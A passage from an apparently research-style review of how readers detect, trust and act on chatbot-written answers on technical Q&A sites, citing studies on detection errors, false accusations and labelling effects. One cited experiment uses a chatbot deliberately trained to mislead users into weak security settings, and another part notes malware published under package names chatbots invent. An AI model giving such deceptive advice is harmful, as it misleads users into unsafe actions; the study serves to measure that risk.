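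Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied this change across generations of models in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, with language models as the judges. The newest judges mistook about 6–7% of texts from older models for human writing, but 13.4% of texts from 2026 models. The judges often gave the same reason for opposite verdicts. Mixtral, an older model, mentioned coherence or transitions in 83.3% of its explanations when it correctly identified AI text, and in 85.6% when it mistook AI text for human writing. Because these rates are nearly equal, a mention of coherence or transitions doesn't help distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones. Language models may not judge as people do, so these error rates can't be used as precise estimates for human readers.

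Developers could deliberately keep some cues reliable. Jakesch and colleagues propose an "AI accent", a distinctive way of writing that would let readers identify a chatbot without a formal notice. This could help when someone reads a chatbot's reply directly, but on a Q&A site, a poster who wants to hide the source could ask another model to remove the accent.

### People whose writing looks machine-made

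Treating polish as proof of a chatbot leads to false accusations against people who write polished prose. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman, 2024) measured how readily readers suspect these writers. In three experiments, US adults read press releases presented with the names and photographs of invented freelancers. People had written all of the press releases, but the researchers made half of them wordier and replaced some words with rarer ones. For example, "Meet friendly villagers" became "Encounter affable villagers".

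Participants wrongly judged 35% to 42% of the press releases to be AI-generated, depending on the group of freelancers. In two of the experiments, the wordier style, which used long and rare words, clearly increased suspicion. Jakesch's participants had wrongly associated the same kind of wording with AI.

The freelancer's apparent identity had a less consistent effect. Participants suspected AI use in 42.2% of the texts under men's names and 35.3% of those under women's names, and the gap appeared mainly when the style was wordy. They suspected it in 42.0% of texts under East Asian names and 35.1% of those under names typical of white Americans, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after accounting for writing style. Suspicion did not differ significantly between Black and white freelancers. The researchers had told participants that the freelancers might have used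 AI, so suspicion may be lower when nobody raises the possibility.

Detectors can also mistake the work of people writing in a second language for AI text. The review *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a 2023 test in which one detector flagged nearly 98% of English-exam essays by Chinese students, while the detectors tested rarely flagged native speakers' texts. According to *Style as a Confound* (2026), non-native speakers' writing often has a smaller range of words, simpler sentences and more repetition, and AI text shares many of these traits. So a detector may flag someone's plain, unaided English, and if they ask a chatbot to improve it, the polish may make a human reader suspicious.

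According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin reported that its detector falsely flagged native and non-native writers at significantly different rates only in texts under 300 words. Many answers on Q&A sites are shorter than that, so the difference may matter there. The paper also mentions anecdotal evidence that both people and detectors mistake some autistic people's writing for AI text, but it doesn't give a rate.

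Human readers vary widely in how often they make such mistakes. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a Japanese web survey in which participants correctly identified human-written text only 31.5% of the time, although a statistical analysis of style was 99.8% accurate on the same material. By contrast, the five skilled readers of articles rarely labeled human writing as AI-generated.

An average rate of false accusations also doesn't show whether the same people receive most of them. People with a formal, tidy style tend to use it in every post, so a reader who mistakes 10% of human answers overall for chatbot answers could misjudge nearly all of these people's answers.

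## Whether readers catch errors and act on unverified answers

A wrong answer can harm a reader only if the reader misses the error and then acts on the answer without testing it. Whether a human or a chatbot wrote the answer therefore affects this risk only if it changes how often answers are wrong, how often readers miss the errors, or how often they act on answers without testing them.

### Multiplying the links

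The chance that a reader acts on an error is

P(acts on an error) = P(wrong) × P(missed, if wrong) × P(acts untested, if missed)

Kabir and colleagues' 2023 study gives figures for the first two links. They judged 52% of ChatGPT's answers wrong, and their participants overlooked 39% of the wrong answers they read:

0.52 × 0.39 ≈ 0.20

On these figures, about one chatbot answer in five is both wrong and accepted. The 39% comes from just twelve participants, who knew they had to look for wrong answers. Readers not told to look for errors would probably miss more.

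For a better chatbot, suppose that 10% of its answers are wrong and that readers miss 51% of the errors:

0.10 × 0.51 ≈ 0.05

That is about one answer in twenty. This second pair of figures is only an illustration, because the 10% is an assumption and the 51% comes from an experiment in which programmers judged something other than forum answers.

Neither product includes the third link, which is the hardest to estimate. If half of the readers who missed an error acted on the answer without testing it, the results would fall to 10% and 2.5%.

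A lower error rate also may not reduce the risk in proportion, because the remaining errors may be harder to spot. Of 100 answers from the 2023 chatbot, 52 would be wrong, and readers would catch 32 of those and miss 20. Suppose a new model corrects only the 32 errors that readers would have caught. Its error rate drops from 52% to 20%, but readers now miss every error and accept as many wrong answers as before. Real improvements are unlikely to be this uneven, but the example shows why we can't estimate the risk by multiplying a new model's error rate by the share of errors readers missed with an older one.

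### How often chatbots err in 2026

Ideally, the first link would be the share of chatbots' answers to ordinary technical questions that are wrong. Researchers in 2026 have measured related quantities instead, and their results depend heavily on how hard the questions are and what counts as an error.

The highest rates come from *HalluHard* (2026), a deliberately difficult test with 950 conversations about law, research, medicine and coding. It measures hallucinations, which are plausible statements that the evidence doesn't support. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in more than 30% of cases with web search and in about 60% without it. These rates are averages across all four fields, and the rate for everyday programming questions is probably much lower.

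*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measures how often models name software packages (bundles of ready-made code that programmers download by name) that don't exist. Five models gave almost 40,000 responses each and invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named. The best model in a 2024 study invented 3.59%, so the best result had not improved in two years. GPT-5.4-mini had the smallest share of responses containing an invented package, 2.15%, but it refused 32% of the prompts. Among the prompts it answered, the share was about 3.1%.

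*Between the Commits* (2026) is closer to everyday work. It analyses replies from a project in which AI wrote all the code, and divides each reply into components, such as a checkable fact, a diagnosis or a proposed fix. Two language models, Claude and Codex, separately scored about 3,900 components. At least one component was inaccurate in 23.0% of replies by Claude's scores and 21.6% by Codex's. Proposed designs and fixes were the least accurate category, though about 92% to 93% were scored as accurate, excluding proposals the project never adopted.

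These figures are compatible because a long reply has many chances to go wrong. If each component is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in a reply with five components is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

A reply with one inaccurate component may still solve the problem, so the figure of about 22% doesn't measure how many answers were useless. It also comes from a single project in which language models did the judging.

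Current chatbots are not fully consistent, even on easy questions. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, describes Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time. The leading model got 92.4% of the questions right on every attempt and the other 7.6% wrong at least once. Its error rate on a single attempt must be lower than 7.6%. The single-attempt rate matters more for a Q&A site, because a poster usually pastes in one reply and readers don't see what the chatbot would have said on a second try.

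The assumed 10% is within the range of these results, but the results don't establish it. If true error rates are between 5% and 30%, and readers miss 51% of errors, they would accept a wrong answer about 3% to 15% of the time.

### Judging code by reading it

The 51% comes from *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, the July 2026 experiment in which Python programmers judged assertions, or checkable statements about code. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Two-thirds of the participants were professional developers. Each participant saw up to ten short functions, each with an assertion that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written, and said whether the assertion described the function correctly. Their average confidence was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether or not the assertion was correct.

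One function returned the items that two lists had in common, listing each item once. The incorrect assertion kept repeated items, so its expected result for `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]` was `[1, 1]` instead of the correct `[1]`. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it. Running the code on those two lists would have revealed the mistake immediately.

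The two accuracy figures can be used to work out how much protection a read-through gives. Suppose readers judge 1,000 answers with the same accuracy, and 100 of the answers are wrong:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 900 correct answers | 666 | 234 |
| 100 wrong answers | 51 | 49 |

Readers accept 717 answers, of which 51 are wrong, so their screening lowers the share of wrong answers only from 10% to about 7%. They also reject 234 good answers, which make up 83% of all their rejections. The calculation assumes that readers are as alert when errors are rare as they were in the experiment, where about half of the assertions were incorrect.

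Participants spent longer on incorrect assertions they recognised as wrong (123 seconds on average) than on those they wrongly accepted (97 seconds). Neither programming experience nor frequent use of language models predicted who would do better. In a follow-up, ten other programmers thought aloud while judging five assertions each. When they decided that an assertion was wrong, they had usually worked through a counterexample. They mentioned intuition in 12 of the 50 judgements, and 7 of those 12 were wrong. This sample is too small to show that intuition does worse than chance, but it gives no reason to rely on intuition.

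Assertions are unusually hard to read because they pack several logical conditions into a line or two. The researchers had also removed those with syntax errors. A forum answer with a misspelled command or an obviously irrelevant explanation would be easier to reject. On the other hand, forum answers usually come with a persuasive explanation.

### How explanations affect confidence

Most of the assertions in that experiment came with a comment explaining them in plain English. Even comments that matched the assertion exactly did not clearly improve accuracy. Vague comments, which left out one of the assertion's conditions, seem to have reduced it. Participants were right 54.3% of the time with a vague comment, compared with 62.7% with no comment. Their average confidence was nevertheless higher with a vague comment (4.25) than with none (3.99).

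The evidence that confidence rose is stronger than the evidence that accuracy fell. Accuracy was significantly lower with vague comments than with exact ones, but the difference between vague comments and no comment could be due to chance. The researchers also made many comparisons without adjusting for how many they made, which makes it more likely that one would look significant by chance.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people in the US, across two main experiments, read language models' answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. In the second experiment, answers came with a long explanation, a short one, or only a statement of certainty, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words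 and the short ones 34.

Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability as the chance that a participant gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher confidence estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. Participants averaged 54% with long explanations and 57% with only the statement of certainty, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

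The models' internal probabilities scored much higher on the same measure, at 75% to 78%. They therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, which the models' ordinary explanations left out. Adding the words "I am not sure" lowered participants' confidence considerably. When Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, participants were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A chatbot that stated its uncertainty accurately would therefore help readers, provided that the person posting its answer didn't delete those statements.

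These participants had little else to rely on, because most were not experts and the researchers had chosen questions that the models answered correctly only 50% to 63% of the time. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. A programmer who knows the subject would have more reason to overrule a chatbot.

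In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated the accuracy of GPT-3's answers, and the researchers classified 56% as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy. Then 96 members of the public rated a mixture of these answers and the doctors' own, without knowing whether a doctor or GPT-3 had written each one.

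| | Doctors | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness, out of 5 | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Tendency to follow the advice, out of 5 | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Participants rated the low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors' answers and said they were about as likely to follow either. The three kinds of answer did not differ significantly in length, emotional tone or reading difficulty, so these features can't fully explain the similar responses.

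However, an answer could be labelled "low accuracy" even if none of the four physicians called it inaccurate, because three votes of "maybe" and one "yes" put it in that group. Six other physicians, who didn't know the source, found no significant difference in accuracy between GPT-3's answers and the doctors'. Some of the participants' trust may therefore have been reasonable. The participants were also imagining themselves as patients, so their ratings may not reflect whether they would actually take a drug or skip an appointment.

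### Following advice in spite of doubts

One small experiment recorded what people did as well as what they said. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, recruited 15 Windows users who did not work in computer security. Each had to set up a simulated work laptop with a chatbot's help. The five tasks covered passwords, the firewall, antivirus software, disk encryption and the automatic screen lock. Participants thought they were testing how useful the chatbot was.

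For the first three tasks, the chatbot ran on a model the researchers had trained to give sound advice. For the last two, they secretly switched to one they had trained to mislead. This second model recommended using passwords of three or four characters, running several antivirus programs at once, opening two network ports to incoming traffic, leaving the disk unencrypted, and turning off the screen lock. The order of the tasks varied, so different people got bad advice on different subjects.

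Eight participants followed all the bad advice they received, four followed some of it, and three followed none. The researchers also say that participants completed 16 of the 30 tasks using bad advice. That doesn't obviously fit the first count, because eight people following it on both tasks and four following it on one would make 20. The lower figure may leave out tasks that participants didn't consider finished. By either count, participants followed the bad advice on more than half of the tasks.

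Participants often followed the misleading chatbot's advice without trusting it. The researchers classified 17 reactions to it as distrust and 11 as trust. One participant, who had no experience of setting up a firewall, did so as instructed but commented, "I have little confidence in their correctness". Another complained that the chatbot gave no good reason for its password advice, then chose a password made from the names of a person and a pet. Others saw nothing wrong, including one who thought that "multiple antiviruses was a smart move".

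Knowledge of the subject seems to have helped participants catch errors. Most of those advised to turn off the screen lock distrusted the advice, because they could see what might happen to an unlocked laptop. Fewer knew that two antivirus programs can interfere with each other, and a second line of defence sounds sensible. Participants also tended to trust the chatbot more when it gave accurate directions through the Windows menus, although accurate directions don't show that the recommended setting is right. Readers could similarly trust a forum answer that correctly explains how to open a configuration file and then recommends a dangerous value.

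The experiment made compliance more likely than it would be on a Q&A site. Participants had instructions to ask the chatbot and act on its advice, had no internet access, and risked nothing of their own. They had also just received mostly good advice on three tasks. Someone reading a Stack Overflow thread can look at other answers, comments and the official documentation. But the participants knew they were talking to a chatbot, so any trouble they had recognising bad advice didn't come from mistaking its source.

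### Whether recognising AI protects readers

Kabir's participants usually recognised ChatGPT's answers but often missed the errors in them. This gives little support to the idea that people who can spot AI text are less easily misled by it, either because they become more careful or because reading closely helps them notice both the source and the errors.

In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026) asked 99 Polish students to read a dialogue that GPT-4 had written about exercise and mental health. A third read an accurate version. Another third read one with false but plausible claims, such as that exercise "detoxifies the brain". The rest read one with invented concepts, such as electromagnetic fields from muscles that realign nerve pathways. The students rated the dialogue's credibility from 1 to 7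 and then said whether they thought it involved an AI or only people.

The students did notice a difference in quality, rating the accurate dialogue 5.30 on average, the plausible falsehoods 3.73 and the invented concepts 3.36. But recognising that an AI was involved made no visible difference to these ratings. The 62% who did gave an average of 4.11, those who thought both speakers were human gave 4.18, and those who were unsure gave 4.10.

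These averages pool the accurate and false dialogues, which could hide an effect. Students who read the accurate dialogue were somewhat more likely to recognise the AI, and this alone would raise the average rating among those who recognised it. Given the recognition rates for each dialogue, students who recognised the AI should have averaged about 4.19 and the others about 4.04 if recognition had no effect. They actually averaged 4.11 and 4.16. After this correction, recognising the AI went with a rating about 0.2 points lower, a difference that chance could easily produce in a group this small.

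Even the corrected figure can't show whether recognising the AI helped students judge the false dialogues. If students who recognised it trusted the false dialogues less and the accurate one more, the two effects would cancel out. The students also rated credibility before anyone asked them about the source, so some may not have thought about AI until afterwards. The study is therefore weak evidence that spotting AI text offers no protection, but it gives no sign of a large benefit.

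Students who scored higher on intellectual humility, meaning they readily admitted that their beliefs about health might be wrong, rated the false dialogues lower than other students did but rated the accurate one about the same. This trait did not predict whether they recognised the AI. Rządeczka and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than conclusive because they used only one dialogue of each kind.

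### What developers say about trust

Developers appear more cautious in surveys than in these experiments. Stack Overflow (2025) found that 84% of survey respondents used or planned to use AI tools in their development process, but 46% said they didn't trust the accuracy of the output, up from 31% a year earlier. Elsewhere, Stack Overflow reports that only 3% said they "highly trust" it. The company's pages give the total share who trusted the output as 29%, 31% or 33%, perhaps because they count different groups of respondents.

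The 2026 survey no longer asked specifically about accuracy. It asked how far respondents trust what AI tools and agents produce "as part of your workflow", and Stack Overflow reports these results:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
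| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure / I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The company adds up the four answers that begin "I trust it" and concludes that trust rose from 31% to 87% in a year. That comparison is meaningless because the answer options changed. A developer who distrusted AI's accuracy in 2025 could choose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without having changed their mind. Only 6.6% were willing to trust AI with important decisions.

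The question about use changed too. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), it was "Do you currently use AI tools in your development process?" in earlier surveys, while the 2026 version was about "AI tools or AI agents in your role at work". Use is clearly heavy either way, since 80% of respondents in 2026 said they used AI for at least an hour a day. Stack Overflow says that 73% of people who use AI coding assistants or agents use them daily.

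The company recruits volunteers for the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Highly engaged users are therefore more likely to take part, as Waters (2026) notes in an article on the 2025 results. People who still visit Stack Overflow regularly may be more sceptical of AI than developers who have stopped, so the survey could overstate distrust. Fewer than half of the 30,903 participants in 2026 answered the question about trust.

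The surveys and experiments don't necessarily contradict each other. A developer can intend to verify everything but mistake a quick read-through for verification and accept a wrong answer. In the assertion experiment, people were as confident about the errors they missed as about the judgements they got right. By contrast, some of Lit's participants doubted the advice but followed it anyway because they didn't know what else to do.

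### Running the code, and the errors in human answers

These figures may overstate the danger, mainly because programmers can run code. A misspelled command or a nonexistent function usually fails at once, and the reader loses a few minutes. In the 2025 survey, 45% of respondents complained that debugging AI-generated code takes a lot of time, which suggests that many developers find the errors, even if only after pasting in the code.

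A chatbot can therefore be useful even if many of its answers are wrong. *Which is a better programming assistant?* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 44 students solved programming tasks, 23 with ChatGPT's help and 21 with Stack Overflow's. Both groups could run their code as they worked, and the researchers scored the results out of 100.

| Type of task | ChatGPT group | Stack Overflow group |
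|---|---|---|
| Writing algorithms | 38.7 | 5.0 |
| Using a software library | 56.2 | 27.4 |
| Fixing faulty code | 65.9 | 84.2 |

In two of the three kinds of task, students who used ChatGPT wrote better code than students who relied on people's answers on Stack Overflow, even though ChatGPT made frequent mistakes. ChatGPT could write code for the exact task, while Stack Overflow often had no matching question. Stack Overflow was more useful for debugging because it had an archive of error messages and their solutions. The groups were small, and the students used an early version of ChatGPT.

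Answers written by people carry the same risks. *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, the 2019 study of Java code on Stack Overflow, found that nearly half of the accepted answers were insecure and that the site held near-identical copies of the same code. Some of that code was probably acceptable when it was posted. An old answer can have hundreds of votes from readers who used it successfully with a version of the software that nobody should still be using. A chatbot trained on such answers may repeat their mistakes, so matching advice from a chatbot and Stack Overflow is weaker confirmation than it seems.

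The difference in risk is what matters to someone choosing between human and chatbot answers, and it depends on the question and the model. In 2023, Bowen Xu's participants noticed far more factual errors in GPT-3.5's answers than in the human ones. With current models, the gap could be much smaller, or even reversed for some kinds of question.

### Advice that is expensive to test

Whether to test an answer depends on what the test costs and what it can reveal. Testing is worthwhile if

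c < p × s × L

where c is the cost of the test, p the chance that the answer is wrong, s the chance that the test reveals the error, and L the loss from acting on a wrong answer. Suppose a reader has read an answer and accepted it, and there is still a 7% chance that it is wrong, as in the earlier table. A ten-minute test that catches 80% of errors is worth doing if a mistake would cost more than about three hours:

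10 minutes / (0.07 × 0.8) ≈ 179 minutes

If the same test catches only 5% of errors, the threshold rises to about 48 hours. A successful run then gives the reader hardly any reassurance, so the reader needs a different kind of check.

Security advice is the clearest example, because a program with weak encryption still produces the right output, and a laptop with unnecessary open ports works normally until somebody exploits them. To check such advice, a reader has to know what an attacker would try, or compare the advice with documentation written by people who know.

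Some faults appear only under rare conditions. Code that works for one user may lose data when two people save at the same moment, and a backup script can run every night for a year before anyone discovers that the files won't restore. A short test on a quiet machine reveals neither problem. Design advice is even slower to check, because the effects of choosing the wrong database may not appear for months.

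Testing other advice can itself cause damage. A command that deletes or converts data may be impossible to undo, so the reader has to try it on a copy first. Installing a package can also run its code immediately. If an attacker has published malware under a name that chatbots tend to invent, someone who installs it to see whether it works may already have run the attacker's code. Looking up the package's publisher and history first takes a few minutes and is much safer than a trial install.

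## How a label or a suspicion of AI changes trust

People usually rate a text lower if they believe a chatbot wrote it, whether or not one did. When nobody mentions the source, they often rate chatbot text as highly as human writing, or higher. To reconcile these findings, we have to distinguish a text's real source from what readers have heard or guessed about it.

### True, stated and suspected source

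The true source of an answer is whoever or whatever wrote it. The stated source is the one a poster, site or researcher gives, truthfully or not. The suspected source is the reader's guess. If a database expert writes a tidy, unlabeled answer and a reader takes it for ChatGPT's, the true source is a person, the suspected source is a chatbot, and there is no stated source.

Researchers can vary both the true source of a text and the source they state. Messingschlager and Appel (2022), for example, used identical human-written stories and changed only the stated author, so any difference in ratings had to come from the label. Suspicion is harder to study because it arises in the reader. If people give low ratings to answers they suspect AI wrote, the suspicion may have lowered the ratings, or the answers' poor quality may have caused the suspicion.

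*Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency* (2024) shows how easily a story's true source and its stated source get mixed up. The study measured how much empathy participants felt for stories by people and by ChatGPT. Some of ChatGPT's stories came from a ready-made collection, and it wrote others in response to the participant's own story.

| ChatGPT's stories | Author shown? | Empathy for people's stories | Empathy for ChatGPT's stories | Difference |
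|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a collection | No | 4.01 | 3.83 | −0.18 |
| From a collection | Yes | 4.10 | 3.61 | −0.49 |
| Written for the participant | No | 3.96 | 4.30 | +0.34 |
| Written for the participant | Yes | 3.93 | 4.02 | +0.09 |

Showing the author moved the difference by a similar amount in the second and third rows, about 0.3 points in favour of people. Taken alone, the second row would suggest that people clearly prefer human stories and the third would suggest the opposite, because the overall result depended on how good ChatGPT's stories were to begin with.

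Studies of automated news also disagree. According to *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public* (2024), some found AI-written news less credible than human-written news, some equally credible, and some more credible. Differences in what readers knew about the source could explain some of this, though the studies also differed in other ways.

### Short stories under true and false labels

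In *Bot or not* (*Judgment and Decision Making*, 2026), Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University varied both who wrote a story and who readers were told had written it. According to the preprint, 1,498 adults each read one short story by either a person or an AI system. The researchers told half of them that a human had written it and the other half that ChatGPT had, so some of the labels were false.

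Participants rated the AI stories as better and more absorbing than the human ones. They also rated stories higher on both measures when they believed the author was human. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that the highest ratings went to AI stories that the researchers had attributed to a person. Weisberg suggests that AI stories are easier to process because they state their themes outright and leave less for the reader to infer than human stories do.

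In two further studies, 905 adults read one human-written story and one AI-written story, and did no better than chance at telling which was which. People who said they knew a lot about AI did better, but those who said they knew a lot about fiction did not. The Star reports that the published paper had nearly 2,000 participants in total, fewer than the preprint.

It is well established that readers rate creative writing lower when it is labeled as AI-generated. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes sixteen experiments with 27,491 participants. In the first five, the effect persisted when the researchers changed the form, point of view and mood of ChatGPT's texts, and even when they replaced the human characters with aliens and robots. Language models have the same bias. *Everyone prefers human writers even AI* (2025), from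 Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, describes an experiment in which 556 people and a panel of models both judged texts partly by their stated author. Someone who asks a chatbot to choose between two answers can avoid this bias by not mentioning who wrote them.

An AI label may lower people's rating of a text without changing what they do. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people a short story labeled as human or AI writing and asked how much money or work they would give to finish reading it. The AI label lowered their rating of the story, but not the time they spent reading or the amount they would give. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more.

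These experiments show that a label can change how people judge a text even when the text stays the same. They can't show whether that change helps or harms readers of technical advice. A story has no correct answer, and readers find out whether they enjoy it by reading it, but a firewall rule can read well and still be wrong. If chatbots are wrong about firewalls more often than people are, a reader has good reason to trust a rule less after learning that a chatbot wrote it. Someone with a broken script also mostly wants it to run, while fiction readers may care about the author's experience and effort.

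An AI label might even help with technical answers by making readers more critical, although the same effect hurts stories. University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* describes an experiment that swapped labels and measured "counterarguing", or picking a story apart while reading it. Counterarguing spoils a story, but readers should pick apart an untested command in the same way.

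*LLM or Human?* summarises two studies of answers that offer the closest evidence to a Q&A site. Parshakov and colleagues found that participants preferred AI-written answers, but less strongly once they learned the source. Walker and colleagues found that students preferred correct AI answers to experts' answers when they didn't know who had written them, but favoured the experts' answers when both were labelled.

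### Research summaries and their expert readers

*LLM or Human?*, the January 2026 study of research abstracts, also tested labels directly. Research abstracts are closer to technical advice than fiction is. The 69 participants had expertise in machine learning, and most had or were working towards a doctorate. The abstracts came from papers written before ChatGPT's release. Each had three versions: the original, one that the language model Llama 3.1 8B had edited, and one that the same model had generated from the rest of the paper.

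The researchers told 36 participants which version they were reading and asked the other 33 to guess. Everyone rated their agreement with statements such as "The abstract is trustworthy" on a scale from −2 to +2.

| Version | Trust, source not stated | Trust, source stated | Clarity, source not stated | Clarity, source stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| Edited by the model | 0.28 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.38 |
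| Generated by the model | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 1.04 |

The researchers conclude that disclosure increased trust in all three versions, even the fully generated one, but the evidence is weak. Trust in generated abstracts rose by only 0.03. The researchers tested whether each average was above zero, not whether it was higher with disclosure than without. The informed group rated every version higher on all five qualities measured, including conciseness. Disclosure could explain that, but the 36 people in the group could also have been slightly more generous raters.

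Comparing versions within each group avoids this problem, since a generous reader rates all three higher. Participants who saw no labels trusted generated abstracts slightly more than human ones (by 0.13), while those who saw labels trusted them less (by 0.23). The studies of stories and answers found the same kind of shift, so experts may not be an exception to the usual pattern. But the researchers didn't test this shift, and it could be chance in a sample this small.

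The result for edited abstracts is more encouraging for people who use a chatbot to tidy their own work. When participants knew the source of all three versions and had to choose one, 55% chose the edited abstract. Those who didn't know the sources showed no clear preference. Knowing that a model had polished a person's text doesn't seem to have put these readers off, and may have made them like it more.

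Participants' comments also differed. Those who had to guess the source wrote about stray errors, pronouns and tone, while those who knew it wrote more about missing numbers and unsupported conclusions. The researchers argue that uncertainty about the source makes readers look for clues and distracts them from the merit of what they read. But they had asked the first group to identify the source and explain their guesses, which would itself make people look for clues.

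### The replicant effect

Most readers on a Q&A site see no label and have to rely on suspicion. In experiments with Airbnb host profiles, Jakesch and colleagues found that participants distrusted hosts whose profiles they thought AI had written, but only if they believed that the set contained both human and AI profiles. They named this the "replicant effect" in 2019. One possible explanation is that readers can't use the source of a profile to compare hosts when every profile has the same source. Once readers believe that some hosts wrote their own profiles, using AI can look like a lack of effort or candour.

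Later evidence is mixed. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, cites thirteen experiments in which disclosing AI use reduced trust whether or not participants had already suspected it. These experiments tested disclosure, not the effect of mixing human and AI writing. *LLM or Human?* offers a partial test, because the participants who had to guess knew that the sources might be mixed. Their average trust was 0.44 for abstracts they believed a model had generated and 0.32 for those they believed a person had written. The replicant effect predicts the reverse. The difference could easily be chance, since participants guessed "generated" only 10 times out of 98, and people probably judge a research summary differently from a stranger offering them a room.

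If the effect does apply to Q&A sites, honest writers will bear much of the cost. Suppose that readers give an answer 4 points for trust if they think a person wrote it and 3 if they suspect a chatbot. Suppose also that they judge the source correctly 73% of the time, the earlier estimate for programmers reading single answers in 2023. The average scores are then

human-written: 0.73 × 4 + 0.27 × 3 = 3.73

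chatbot: 0.27 × 4 + 0.73 × 3 = 3.27

So human writers lose 0.27 points on average because readers wrongly suspect them of using a chatbot. If chatbots wrote only 10% of the answers, people who wrote their own would suffer 77% of the total loss of trust, because they would have written 77% of the suspected answers. The loss is also uneven. Someone whom readers suspect in every post scores 3 each time, as low as a chatbot they always recognise.

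Readers of research abstracts were even less accurate than these assumptions. They suspected human-written abstracts of being generated or edited by a model about as often as those that were: 18 of 32 (56%) compared with 35 of 66 (53%). One participant attributed a human author's "unnecessarily complicated phrases" to a model. Another first took a human-written abstract for the work of a non-native speaker, then decided that its structure pointed to a language model.

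An accusation of using AI can have serious consequences. *LLM or Human?* describes a PhD student whom the University of Minnesota expelled after faculty members judged that parts of his exam answers resembled ChatGPT's. He said he had used AI only to check his grammar.

Jeffrey Hancock, who worked on the profile experiments, told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) that there could be more AI text than human text within years, and that people might then stop trusting each other by default. But the replicant effect suggests that if nearly everyone used a chatbot, the penalty for suspected use might shrink, because the suspicion would no longer set anyone apart.

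### Accusations in book reviews

Experiments prompt people to think about AI, so they can't show how often readers become suspicious on their own. Dibia looked for unprompted accusations in 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers in eight categories. GPT-5.2 scored how strongly each reviewer suspected that AI had written the book. Dibia checked 50 of the reviews without seeing the model's scores and reached the same verdict on 49.

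The model flagged 38 reviews, or 4.4%. The rate was 35% for books about generative AI (13 of 37 reviews) and 3% for all other books. The sample included only critical reviews that other shoppers had found helpful, so the share of all readers who suspect AI could be much lower. It could also be higher, since people don't write down every suspicion.

Two of the flagged reviews turned out not to mention AI authorship. The other 36 gave these main grounds:

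| Main ground for the accusation | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Style of the prose | 8 |
| No evidence given | 7 |
| Shallow or generic content | 7 |
| Poor writing or editing | 4 |
| Visible traces, such as AI-generated pictures | 4 |
| An author who may not exist | 3 |
| Factual errors | 2 |
| Unlike the author's earlier work | 1 |

Most of these are complaints about quality that could also apply to bad human writing. One reviewer acknowledged this, calling a book "either AI slop, poorly edited, or English is not the writer's first language". Reviewers also took bad grammar as a sign of AI, whereas the skilled readers in Russell and colleagues' experiment associated AI with flawless grammar.

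Suspicion of AI also varies with a book's subject. Among reviewers who strongly complained of shallow content, 13% also blamed AI if the book was about AI, compared with 4.4% if it was about history, gardening or self-help. Books about AI may contain more generated text, so the difference doesn't prove that the topic misled anyone. But readers may well be quicker to suspect an answer about ChatGPT's programming interface than one about printer drivers.

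Dibia can show that two accusations were wrong, because they concerned books from 2018 and 2019. There is no way to know whether the other 34 were right, because nobody has a reliable list of which books contain AI text and a detector could not reliably tell. In one test that Dibia cites, leading detectors caught 97% of AI-written literary prose from ordinary prompts but only 3% from a model tuned on a particular author's works. Some accusations are more credible, such as those against two gardening books whose reviewers separately pointed to a nonexistent author or AI-generated images.

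The most relevant cases for technical writing are six accusations of AI use against guides to computer-security exams, four of them against the same book. Reviewers cited style or poor writing, or gave no reason. Such guides follow a published list of exam topics, so they tend to be formulaic whoever writes them, as do many good answers to standard programming questions.

### Whether posters should disclose

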